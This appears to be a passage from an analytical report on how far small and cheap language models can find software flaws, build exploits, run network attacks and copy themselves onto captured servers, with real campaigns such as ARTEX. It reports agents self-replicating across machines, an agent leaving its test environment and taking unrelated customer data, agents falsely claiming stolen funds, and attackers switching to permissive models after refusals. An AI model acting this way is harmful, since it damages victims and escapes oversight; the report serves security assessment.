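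The missed target was partly bad luck. Gemma found it in all 17 repeat scans of the relevant file, and gpt-oss-20b's finding survived review in 11 of 14 repeats. clearbluejar then added a stage in which the same model had to trace each finding back to a point where an attacker could supply data. That cut Gemma's 30 findings to five and gpt-oss-20b's 21 to four. When given the FreeBSD flaw, the new stage kept it in all five tries. The shorter lists are easier to check, but they may not contain a much higher proportion of real flaws. clearbluejar describes the remaining findings as code that an attacker can reach but that has other limits in place.

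### Does the system matter more than the model?

Fort argues that the scaffold and the security knowledge people build into it determine how many flaws a system finds. Anthropic's own scaffold ranks files by how likely they are to contain flaws, starts a separate agent on each, and then filters the reports. Fort therefore considers it fair to give a model isolated code, since isolating suspicious code is a normal job for a scaffold. A model that costs a hundredth as much can also examine all the code, while an expensive one may have to be selective.

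AISLE has also found flaws in heavily examined software. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports that the company has found more than 200 publicly registered flaws. OpenSSL disclosed 23 flaws over three releases and credited AISLE with 20 of them. AISLE also found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its work there, matching the three that Anthropic had found.

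This record, which rests on other people's acceptance of the reports, is strong evidence that AISLE's system works. It is weaker evidence about small models, because the company uses a range of models and has sometimes used Anthropic's. The comparison with Anthropic also depends on how much effort each company put into its projects and how many findings are still unpublished. Both companies have a commercial interest in Fort's argument that the system is more important than the model, because AISLE sells the system and Anthropic sells the model.

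In *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), Semgrep makes a more direct comparison by testing models on a type of flaw in which an application hands over a record without checking that the user is allowed to see it. Semgrep's scaffold uses ordinary code to find where the application accepts requests, then directs the model to those places. GPT-5.5 had an F1 score of 61% in this scaffold and 20% in a general coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53% in the scaffold, while a Claude Code entry that combined Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 scored 28%. These differences of 41 and 25 points are larger than the 22-point difference between the best and worst models without the scaffold.

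GLM-5.2 was the best of the models without it, at 39%. It is open-weight but has about 750 billion parameters, so its success against Claude Code doesn't show what a model small enough to run on a workstation could do.

These were single runs, and GLM-5.2 later fell to 26.8% on the same type of flaw in Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 65.6% with only a guided prompt, more than either model had scored in Semgrep's scaffold two months earlier. A better model can make up for a missing scaffold. PentesterLab (2026) also reports that Winfunc, which found six flaws in the web server NGINX with GLM models, has been removing parts of its scaffold as models improve.

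Fort's argument for searching with many cheap models also depends on the models finding different flaws. SRLabs tested four models, including Gemma 4 with about 3.8 billion active parameters, on two codebases. Together they reported far more types of flaw than any one model did. But SRLabs counted reported categories without confirming that the flaws were real, so false alarms could account for some of the variety. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) used a codebase with 27 known flaws and scanned it five times with each of five models. Together the models found eight flaws, only one more than the best model alone, and all of them missed the other 19. Semgrep chose its hardest codebase for this test, and none of the five models was small, but the result suggests that models trained on similar material tend to miss the same flaws.

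### From a flaw to a working exploit

Anthropic restricted Mythos mainly because it could build exploits, an ability that Fort's tests barely address. He told the models which of FreeBSD's defences would not stop an attack and asked how someone could exploit the flaw. Most gave a sensible outline, although gpt-oss-20b's contained some functions that don't exist. He then described a practical obstacle that Mythos had overcome. No model proposed the same solution. Several suggested alternatives, but nobody ran them. Fort acknowledges that this does not demonstrate an exploit and says that AISLE doesn't build exploits.

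Even among the best hosted models, detecting a flaw is very different from exploiting it. Carlini and colleagues gave two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and the later Mythos, flaws in the Firefox browser that Opus 4.6 had found. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap on two new benchmarks by outside researchers. ExploitBench gives a model the fix for each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and asks for an exploit. All the models could trigger flaws, but Mythos gained full control of the program in 21 cases. The only other model to do so managed it in two, with a proprietary scaffold. On ExploitGym's 898 known flaws, Mythos succeeded on 157 within two hours and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic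 ran these Claude tests itself, although ExploitBench's creators checked the results.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow security tasks as Opus 4.6, a hosted model that rarely built a working exploit. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, reached a similar conclusion. Drew Dennison, Semgrep's chief technology officer, told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at building exploits.

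That gap has since narrowed for large open-weight models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August because of the model's hacking ability. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.3 more than doubles its predecessor's scores on exploitation benchmarks. In Saebo and colleagues' tests, which supplied a description of each flaw, GLM-5.3 was among the open-weight models that completed most of the automatically checked risky jobs. But Kimi K3, another large open-weight model, still had no verified success on the hardest tests in Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

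There is much less evidence that small models can write exploits. The picoCTF results showed that they can solve security puzzles that require simple exploits, but neither Fort nor clearbluejar had a small model build an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw. Scaffolds that retry are well suited to writing exploits, because running an exploit shows whether it works.

A working exploit also proves that a finding is real, which is why Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026) treats exploit-building as the most important advance in the model. A small model that could at least trigger the flaws it reports could discard many of its own false alarms. nano-analyzer doesn't do this, so its results may understate what small models could do in a better scaffold.

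### Patching

Patching received less testing than detection in this dispute. gpt-oss-120b proposed essentially the same fix for the OpenBSD flaw as OpenBSD's developers had used, but Fort did not apply and test it. A good patch has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else. A model that mislabels corrected code as vulnerable can't reliably judge its own patch, so a small model would need the program's tests to check its patches, and preferably an input that triggered the original flaw.

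Even strong models need such checks. Semgrep's founder reports that Claude wrote two significant vulnerabilities into the company's own code and ignored Semgrep's warnings about them. People also limit how quickly flaws get fixed. By 22 May 2026, maintainers had received 1,596 reports of flaws found by Mythos, and 97 fixes had reached the affected projects.

A published patch can help attackers too, because it shows them which code was flawed. They can then give a model the isolated function, much as Fort did, without searching a codebase or sorting through false alarms. Small models are therefore probably more useful to attackers for exploiting known flaws on unpatched machines than for finding new flaws.

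## How much of a network attack can a small model carry out alone?

A working exploit gets an attacker into one machine. In a network attack, the attacker then has to find passwords and other useful information there, gain full control of the machine (called root access on Linux), move to other machines, and steal data or install something. According to AISI, such attacks chain dozens of steps across several machines and take human experts hours to weeks.

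In laboratory experiments, small downloadable models often broke into an easy, undefended machine and sometimes continued the attack from there. Crossing a larger network took either a frontier model or a scaffold in which expert-written code handled most of the attack.

Researchers at the University of Virginia (You and colleagues) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on one deliberately vulnerable machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety group Palisade Research, describes a longer task in which agents had to break into a server and install a working copy of a model on it. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks by hosted models on simulated company networks, with and without the scaffold it is named after. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers Zero Energy,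 a simulated network with much stronger security.

| Test | Model | Hardware | Scaffold | Target | Defences | Human help | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia | 8B, small and downloadable | Windows PC | Controller that ranks targets and checks commands | One very vulnerable machine | None | Hand-written ranking rules | 6 of 55 services |
| Palisade | Qwen3.6-27B, small and open-weight | One A100 | General coding agent | One server with one easy flaw | None | Server's address | 16 of 48 runs |
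| Palisade | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, open-weight but not small | Two H100s | Another general coding agent | Same server | None | Server's address | 9 of 47 runs |
| Plain shell | Claude Sonnet 4, hosted | Provider's servers | Command line | 40 networks with known flaws | No defenders | Expert-written prompt | 3 of 40 networks |
| Incalmo | Claude Sonnet 4, hosted | Provider's servers | Incalmo | Same 40 networks | No defenders | Expert-written attack components | 37 of 40 networks |
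| Incalmo | Claude Haiku 3.5, hosted | Provider's servers | Incalmo | Ten of those networks | No defenders | Expert-written attack components | 6 to 9 of 10 networks |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, hosted | Provider's servers | Agent on a Linux machine | Hardened network with no planted route | Automatic protection, no response team | Goal only, plus an accidental head start | 12 of 12 runs |

Success means something different in each test, so you can't use the last column to rank the models. The range for Haiku 3.5 is the one Singer and colleagues give for all ten models they tried.

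Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B on an A100, a data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, though they describe the model as within reach of consumer hardware. A gaming card would have to run it at lower precision, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would carry out attacks that way.

### Breaking into one machine

The Virginia agent's controller ranked the target's open services (programs that accept connections from other machines), and the model, dolphin3-cyber-8b, had a limited number of tries at each. You et al. gave the model no further training and counted a service as broken only if the agent proved it could run commands on the target. Over three runs, the agent succeeded on six of 55 services, or 10.9%.

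The six successes came from the same two services in every run. One of them gives full control to anyone who connects, and the controller had ranked it first. On the other services, the model often chose the wrong tool or made up options for it. After a failure, it tended to try much the same command again in different words.

An attacker needs only one way in, and by that standard the agent took over the machine in all three runs, which lasted about four minutes each. But the model may have contributed nothing to this result. A simple script that worked down the controller's list would plausibly have broken into the same two services, and You and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test one. The target has also been a standard teaching machine since 2010, so the model may have learned how to attack it from published walkthroughs.

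The Palisade agents had to do more on their own. They started with the server's address, but had to find a flaw in its web application, use it to get login details, log in and gain root access. Excluding runs where the model refused, Qwen3.6-27B gained root access in 58% of runs and the much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 64%.

Two other models, each with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, shared the same hardware and scaffold. The older one, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, gained root in 36% of runs. Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, did so in 81%, more often than the 122-billion-parameter model. Better training evidently made a large difference without any increase in size.

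Most of the failed break-ins stopped because the model couldn't get login details. Qwen3.6-27B found the web application in all 48 runs but got login details in only 28. It then gained root in all 28.

The targets made that last part easy. Each server had one simple flaw, and the application behind it stored the login details for the whole machine, which Air and colleagues say real web applications rarely do. Nothing limited the number of attempts or monitored for intruders. A 58% success rate on such a server is therefore weak evidence of the chance of breaking into an ordinary company's website.

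Retraining might help small models with the choices that the Virginia model got wrong. You et al. cite Hackphyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that Rigaki, Catania and Garcia fine-tuned for network-security tasks in 2024, and report that it performs comparably to much larger commercial models. But Hackphyr worked in a simulator, where a model does not have to deal with malformed commands, unsupported options and programs that stop to ask for input, all common causes of failure for the Virginia agent. Hackphyr is evidence that a small model can learn to choose sensible moves, but an attack on a real machine also requires handling these problems.

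### Installing a copy on the captured machine

After gaining root, the Palisade agents had to find the model's files, send them to the captured server, install the software that runs the model and start it. The run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

For the open-weight models, Air and colleagues split the work between two agents. The first broke in, then was supposed to start the second with a fresh context and pass it the login details. The hosted Claude Opus 4.6 did everything in one session.

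| Runs that reached each stage | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the task | 48 | 31 | 47 | 36 |
| Got login details | 28 | 27 | 34 | 35 |
| Gained root | 28 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| Started the second agent | 27 | 10 | 15 | not needed |
| Copied the model's files | 27 | 4 | 9 | 35 |
| Started the model on the target | 16 | 4 | 9 | 34 |
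| Copy answered requests | 16 (33%) | 4 (13%) | 9 (19%) | 29 (81%) |

The 122-billion-parameter model wasted half of its break-ins because the first agent never started the second. The same failure occurred on later targets, and across all of its attacks the model gained root 227 times but started the second agent 101 times. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B started the second agent after only 10 of its 25 break-ins.

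Starting another program is simple enough for ordinary code to do. If both models had always started the second agent, and the remaining steps had gone as well as they did in the runs that got that far, the larger model would have finished 18 of 47 runs (38%) and the smaller one 10 of 31 (32%). Both figures are close to the 33% for Qwen3.6-27B. Much of the difference between these three models may therefore come from one step that a slightly better scaffold would handle.

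The scaffolds also differed. The 122-billion-parameter model ran in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI, and the smaller ones ran in Qwen Code. This difference can't fully explain the missed handovers, since Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B shared a scaffold and only one of them had the problem.

Qwen3.6-27B never got login details in 20 runs, and it failed in another 11 between copying the files and starting the model. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to full contexts and transfers that timed out, rather than to a lack of ability. That seems plausible for a small model, and it would mean that a scaffold with better memory or longer time limits could make some of these runs succeed.

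An earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues, which Air and colleagues cite, tested the copying stage without the break-in. Qwen2.5-32B, also a small open-weight model, copied itself in 70% of attempts when it had direct access to the target. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself after 57% of its break-ins. Small models can often copy themselves once they have access, although the two experiments are too different for the gap between these rates to mean much.

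#### Comparison with frontier models

Air and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, a large hosted model, at 33%. The comparison is not quite fair to GPT-5.4, which had to install the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model (about 119 GB) because OpenAI's weights were not available to copy, while Qwen3.6-27B copied its own smaller files. The two also used different scaffolds. Because there were so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 22% to 47% for Qwen3.6-27B and 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4.

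Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained root on this server in all 36 of its runs but finished the attack in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, finished it in 29 of 36. Frontier models could already break into the server, so all of their improvement came in the steps after that. Small models may also improve at those later steps, but they still have room to improve at breaking in.

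Counting refused runs lowers the success rates. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124 runs against the first server, so it finished 7% of all its runs, while Qwen3.6-27B finished 27% of its runs. The rates without refusals better indicate what a determined attacker could do, because the refusals were erratic. The larger model refused 78% of runs in one later set of attacks and none of the 114 runs in another.

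#### From one copy to the next

A working copy can in principle attack another machine. Air and colleagues tested this by launching attacks on new machines from the saved states of captured ones. The 122-billion-parameter model installed a working copy in 9% of non-refusing runs at the second stage and 6% at the third. Multiplied by the 19% rate at the first stage, these give about a one in 900 chance of succeeding at all three stages with one attempt at each. An agent that retried at each stage would have a better chance.

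They also ran one chain without saved states or human intervention. Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, using a different flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. This single run shows that a small open-weight model can complete such a chain, but not how often it would succeed.

The researchers had also made sure that every target was vulnerable, had a large enough graphics processor and was reachable under a name the agent already knew. Few servers on the internet have such processors. Air and colleagues expect that, outside the laboratory, the main obstacle would be finding such servers that are reachable and easy to break into.

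### Crossing a whole network

Singer and colleagues built networks of 22 to 50 machines each. The agent had to capture some machines before it could reach the valuable data or critical machines behind them. One network reproduced the one in the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. In that breach, attackers entered through web servers, found passwords in plain text and used them to copy data from 48 databases.

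Claude Sonnet 4 got something of value in only 3 of the 40 networks when it had just a command line and a prompt written with the help of a security expert. This was the best result among the existing systems that Singer and colleagues tried. In their logs of this setup with Sonnet 4 and two other large models, 47% to 90% of the commands had nothing to do with a route that would work. The models also made mistakes on relevant steps, and their context filled with long outputs, such as more than 30,000 characters of file paths from one command.

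With Incalmo, the model instead chooses among five high-level actions:

- scan part of the network
- move to another machine
- gain higher privileges on a machine
- search a machine for passwords and data
- take data out of the network

Ordinary code carries out each action, using a library of exploits for known flaws. Other components record what the agent has found, work out possible routes to a target and keep control of captured machines. The model can retrieve this information as needed.

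With the Incalmo scaffold, the same Sonnet 4 succeeded in 37 of 40 networks. Success required capturing only one valuable item in one of five attempts, and both setups had five attempts. With Incalmo, the model succeeded every time in 28 of the networks, but it captured everything of value in only nine. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

#### What happened without parts of the scaffold

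Singer and colleagues then tested ten hosted models on ten of the networks and removed parts of Incalmo to see which ones mattered.

| Version of Incalmo | Networks in which each model succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Complete | 6 to 9 of 10 |
| Model can't consult the records or possible routes | 1 to 5 fewer |
| Model gets 19 low-level actions instead of the five high-level ones | 0 of 10 |

The last row is the strongest evidence in the study. Each model could still consult the records and possible routes, and it had the same low-level actions that Incalmo's own code uses, but none of the ten models could combine them into a successful attack.

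A smaller test on three networks suggests why. Sonnet 3.5 failed on all three when it carried out all five high-level actions itself instead of leaving them to code, but succeeded on all three when it took over only the movement between machines. The model could do one difficult part if the others were reliable, as one would expect when errors add up over many steps.

Changing the model mattered much less. The ten models included cheaper ones such as Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2 Flash. With Incalmo, the companies' smaller models as a group succeeded in nine of the ten networks, while their larger models succeeded in two with the plain command line. Haiku 3.5 was sometimes inefficient. In one run it captured the same 15 web servers twice, losing 35 minutes, before reaching the databases.

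This doesn't establish that a model on someone's own computer could do the same. All ten models were hosted, and "smaller" here means smaller than other models from the same company. Singer and colleagues also tried open-weight models but got meaningful results only from closed ones. In the plain command-line setup, DeepSeek and Llama 3 models failed to follow instructions or write correct commands. Newer small models are much better at both, as the Palisade break-ins suggest. They should also cope well with choosing among Incalmo's five actions, but its published tests don't include such a model.

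#### How much planning is left for the model?

Incalmo's code supplies the exploits and can suggest the route, but the model still decides what to do next and when to stop, and it made mistakes in both. Some runs ended after the first valuable item, although the model could have requested more routes. The three failures came in networks that the agent had to scan from outside and again from a compromised machine inside. The models didn't seem to take into account that the second scan could find different things.

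Singer and colleagues did not try replacing the model with a simple program that follows the suggested routes, so, as in the Virginia study, we don't know how much the language model added. They also tested Caldera, an established attack tool that has more than 1,000 actions and uses no language model, and it made little progress in these networks. This is some evidence that an attack needs flexible decisions, but Caldera also lacked the components that made Incalmo reliable.

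The networks contained only known flaws, and nobody was defending them. In one inspired by the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, Incalmo gained root on all 15 critical machines in 12 to 18 minutes. An attacker would first have to supply a new exploit to use it against a fully patched network.

### A network with no planted route

In all of these tests, someone had put a way in for the agent to find. But AISI designed Zero Energy, the secure network of a fictional research company, without deliberately leaving a route to the goal. The security firm SpecterOps helped with the design, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, helped to review it.

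According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the network had three separately administered parts, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated administrator workstation, and software that detects attacks on individual machines. The agent started without login details and had to obtain the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that would give it control of the research systems.

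Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and a technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older frontier model, never succeeded. The Astra models formed and tested theories about the defences, and built or repaired tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

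The network was less secure than its design suggests. A faulty router setting let the agents reach protected systems without first capturing a machine on the edge of the network. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work properly in the simulation. The software defences ran automatically, but no security team was there to respond. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what customers can get them to do.

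Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but adds that many real networks may be less secure than the test network (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). Help Net Security quotes his view that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks without human help.

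Nothing in the small-model experiments comes close to this. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. The Virginia runs lasted minutes, and Qwen3.6-27B averaged less than an hour per machine in its chain. A small model would have to stay on task for much longer than it did in these tests and solve problems without being given a method. A frontier model from earlier in the same year failed at this every time.

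### Which stages small models manage

Small open-weight models did best at breaking into machines with easy, familiar flaws. They could also copy files and set up software afterwards, but less reliably, and their runs often failed because of missed handovers or failed setup steps that had little to do with hacking. They were weakest when an attempt failed and they had to think of a different approach.

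The evidence for movement across a larger network comes from hosted models. Cheap hosted models could do it when Incalmo carried out each action for them, but even the best models failed without its high-level actions. A capable small model might also do well with Incalmo, but its success would be due largely to the people who wrote the attack components.

How much the scaffold contributed differs from test to test. In the Virginia study, it may account for the entire result. In the Palisade experiment, general coding agents supplied no attack methods, so the break-ins were mostly due to the models, though the targets were easy and the models had help dividing the work.

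We can't tell from these experiments whether a small model could choose vulnerable targets on the open internet, avoid detection by a security team or keep its access for weeks. A human attacker could do some of that work and leave the model the stages it handles well.

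## Are attackers already using cheap and small models in this way?

Attackers are using cheap models, but there is much less evidence that they are using small ones. Since August 2026, criminals and state-backed groups have used AI agents to break into organisations. These agents most often ran on cheap Chinese models accessed over the internet. The clearest cases of malware built on a model small enough to run on a workstation date from 2025, and one of those was an academic demonstration.

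| Case | Model | Where it ran | What the model decided | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LameHug, July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, small and open-weight | Hugging Face's service | How to word commands for tasks that people had set | Real attack, described as a pilot |
| PromptLock, August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b, small and open-weight | Software for running models locally | How to write the attack scripts | Academic proof of concept |
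| Hermes Agent campaign, May 2026 | DeepSeek, version and size not reported | DeepSeek's servers | Which flaws and targets to try | The agent's reported attempts all failed |
| ARTEX attacks, from August 2026 | Most often DeepSeek Flash, size not reported | Mostly outside providers | Most steps after the operator set a goal | Many confirmed break-ins |

### Malware that asks a model for commands

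In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, malware that the Russian state hacking group APT28 had sent to victims from a hijacked email account. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, the program contained task descriptions in ordinary language instead of the harmful code that malware normally carries. It sent the descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the model that Wei and colleagues improved with eight GPU-hours, and ran the commands the model returned.

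This made LameHug harder to detect, because a scan of the file would find no code for stealing data. But Gianpaolo Russo of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, said that the human operators had scripted all the control and left only low-level work to the model. He called the operation "fairly primitive" and thought it was a trial run. In Incalmo, by contrast, the model chooses the next move and ordinary code handles the commands.

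LameHug's developers also depended on a provider, because they used a hosting service instead of running the open weights themselves. They may have had little choice, since even at 4 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB, far too much to send in an email or run unnoticed on an ordinary office computer.

PromptLock, a piece of ransomware, came closer to a small local model carrying out an attack. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Ankura (2025), a consulting firm, reports that PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, a program for running downloaded models on one's own computer. For each attack, the model wrote new scripts that could steal and encrypt files on several operating systems. Ankura thought PromptLock was probably a proof of concept, and it later turned out to be an academic one. It is evidence that someone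 can build ransomware around a small local model, but not that criminals have done so.

### An agent that chose its own targets

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an attacker who let a model decide much more. The attacker, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, used the messaging app Telegram to send orders to Hermes Agent, an open-source agent framework. The agent used a DeepSeek model running on DeepSeek's own servers.

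Unit 42 recovered the log of a session on 7 May 2026. It found no further instructions from the operator after the first one, and the agent went through four stages:

1. It downloaded a public exploit for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and searched the internet for installations. It found 84, but the exploit failed because it needed a setting that the vulnerable target didn't have.
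2. It gave up on Langflow, checked how widely people used ten other families of software, and looked through recent exploits on the code-sharing site GitHub. It chose one for n8n, a popular tool for automating office work.
3. From 25,209 exposed n8n installations in China, it sampled about 100, probed about 40 and found three with a vulnerable version.
4. None of the three met the exploit's other requirements. The agent scanned more than 50 further installations and found none that did.

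This was more flexible than the Virginia model, which tended to repeat a failed command in different words. But the agent made poor decisions. It favoured the n8n exploit partly because many GitHub users had starred it, and identified an essential requirement only after it had started looking for victims.

Unit 42 argues that the agent came close to succeeding, since only the targets' settings prevented the break-ins. That seems generous, because checking whether an exploit's conditions hold is a large part of choosing a target. Unit 42 also says the agent did hundreds of hours of human targeting work in minutes, which is hard to believe because the search probed only about 40 addresses. A conventional scanning script could probably have searched them as quickly.

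The same attacker had more success working manually. They used ordinary scripts and known exploits to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems. All the break-ins that Unit 42 confirmed came from this manual work.

The attacker had also set up GPT-5.4 and Claude through a proxy service that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account probably linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls pushed the attacker towards DeepSeek. This is plausible, although the recovered Claude sessions contained only connection tests and similar setup work.

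### How ARTEX works

On 26 July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub. It is a scaffold for penetration testing, in which someone with the owner's permission attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that attackers first used it within weeks of its release.

ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator connects it to one or more outside models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* summarises Microsoft's account of how it works. The operator names the targets, and one model call breaks the job into objectives that can be checked for completion. Planner and worker agents then scout and attack the targets in repeated cycles, and a reporter agent describes what they found and how to reproduce it. Smaller subtasks,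 separate roles and checkable goals also helped small models in the scaffold experiments.

Shared scaffolds for attacks existed before ARTEX. In 2025, iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* described HexStrike AI, which connects hosted models such as Claude and GPT to about 150 security tools. The security company Check Point had found posts in which alleged criminals discussed using it against newly disclosed flaws.

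Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports a warning from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, that nothing in ARTEX's software enforces the limits on where its agents may go. The agents stay within their permitted targets only if the settings are right and the model follows its instructions. In one case, during a researcher's security benchmarks, an ARTEX agent left its isolated test environment and took customer data from WorkOS, a company unconnected to the test. The researcher deleted the data.

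### Which models attackers connect to it

On 13 November 2026, the FBI published a notice on ARTEX. Infosecurity Magazine quotes its finding that Chinese models were the most common on attacker-controlled installations, with DeepSeek's Flash family "dominating usage". The FBI's reasons are that the models are capable enough, cost relatively little, and showed no observable guardrails when the operator presented the work as penetration testing.

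The FBI's finding covers the models' price and how readily they comply with requests, but it doesn't establish that they are small. DeepSeek uses the name Flash for cheaper models, but a cheap model can still be too large for a workstation, as gpt-oss-120b is. One Flash model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, is open-weight, but that doesn't indicate its size either. The ARTEX attacks can't count as evidence about small models unless the model's version and parameter count are known.

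Check Point's researchers could see directly how attackers use ARTEX because ten misconfigured installations exposed their full databases to the internet. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek Flash models appeared most often in these installations too, while three of the ten had American models set up. The researchers saw refusals only when an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5. That operator then changed the settings to use more permissive Chinese models.

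One of the operations cost only $700 to $1,500 in model use, by Check Point's estimate. From 14 to 29 October, two ARTEX systems attacked ten services that distribute iPhone apps outside Apple's store, trying to obtain certificates, the digital credentials that developers use to sign apps. Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) reports that the agents, running mainly on DeepSeek and Kimi models, processed about 36 billion tokens.

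That is two to four cents per million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on AISI's secure network cost about $2.30 per million tokens, and at that rate the certificate operation would have cost about $83,000. The comparison is rough, since providers charge less for text the model has already processed, and agents resend the same context many times. Still, a large price difference matters a lot to an attacker planning thousands of attempts.

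### What the attacks achieved

The agents in the certificate operation stole more than 300 certificates and their passwords, but only three certificates passed the validity checks. That works out to between $233 and $500 per usable certificate.

In another campaign, the operator gave the agents a list of 13 sites for trading Chinese mobile-game accounts. In about five days, the agents collected more than 190,000 logins for one game. About 3.3% of a tested sample still worked, which suggests that roughly 6,000 of the logins were usable. Some of the servers had stored the logins in files that anyone could download, so finding them took more persistence than skill.

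A third campaign aimed to steal cryptocurrency. Over four days, the agents worked through 292 objectives, sent 400,791 messages and reported 230 security findings, but the operator earned nothing. Check Point found that the agents sometimes took a successful reply from a server as proof that they had stolen the money. Small models in the Mingbird tests made similar false claims of success. In ARTEX, the scaffold was partly responsible, because comparing the attacker's account balance before and after a supposed theft would have caught the mistake.

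The largest reported attacks affected many more people:

- **South Korean banks.** The attacker stole personal information on about 67,000 people. According to Phillips (2026), in *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*, the security company CrowdStrike thinks the suspect used both ARTEX and Claude Code. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that the institutions lacked basic protections such as a second login check.
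- **ConnectWise.** A group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state compromised this supplier's cloud backup service and went after its customers. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the security company Huntress found at least 162 compromised customer environments.
- **Vapor Panda.** This Chinese espionage group attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders had been active inside nine of them.
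- **A South Korean gang.** Police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, in which the attackers mostly used ARTEX and stole about 8.2 million records.

Some of the published totals are too high. Several outlets wrote that the ConnectWise attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customer environments, but the FBI statement quoted in Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* refers to "attempted authentication". Huntress's 162 would be about 7% of those attempts. For Vapor Panda, The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* gives about 140 breached targets, while Help Net Security reports nine confirmed cases. The larger figure may include break-ins that CrowdStrike has not confirmed, or it may be a mistake.

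These attacks also involved more than a cheap model alone. The South Korean bank attacks used Claude, a large hosted model, and a person directed Vapor Panda's agents at the important decisions. The FBI's finding about DeepSeek covers ARTEX installations in general, so it doesn't show which model the attackers used in each break-in. The certificate theft is better evidence of what cheap hosted models can do, because Check Point could see both the models and the results.

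### How fast the intrusions were

The FBI warns that in some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. IBTimes Australia points out that this figure describes the fastest cases and isn't an average. Kiến Thức's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc dùng AI tự động hóa tấn công* attributes it to Microsoft's data.

Individual stages can go much faster. Microsoft saw an agent search GitHub for passwords and keys that developers had published by accident, use one to enter a company's cloud account, and steal data within five minutes. Google's researchers describe a case in which attackers went from one compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. In both cases the attacker started with valid login details or quickly found some, and so could skip the stage where Palisade's agents most often failed.

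The FBI also says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks. Check Point's records fit this claim, since operators mostly set a goal and then asked about progress. But someone who leaves the work to agents may still be skilled. Nobody has compared novices who use ARTEX with novices who don't, so we don't know how much it increases a person's ability to carry out attacks.

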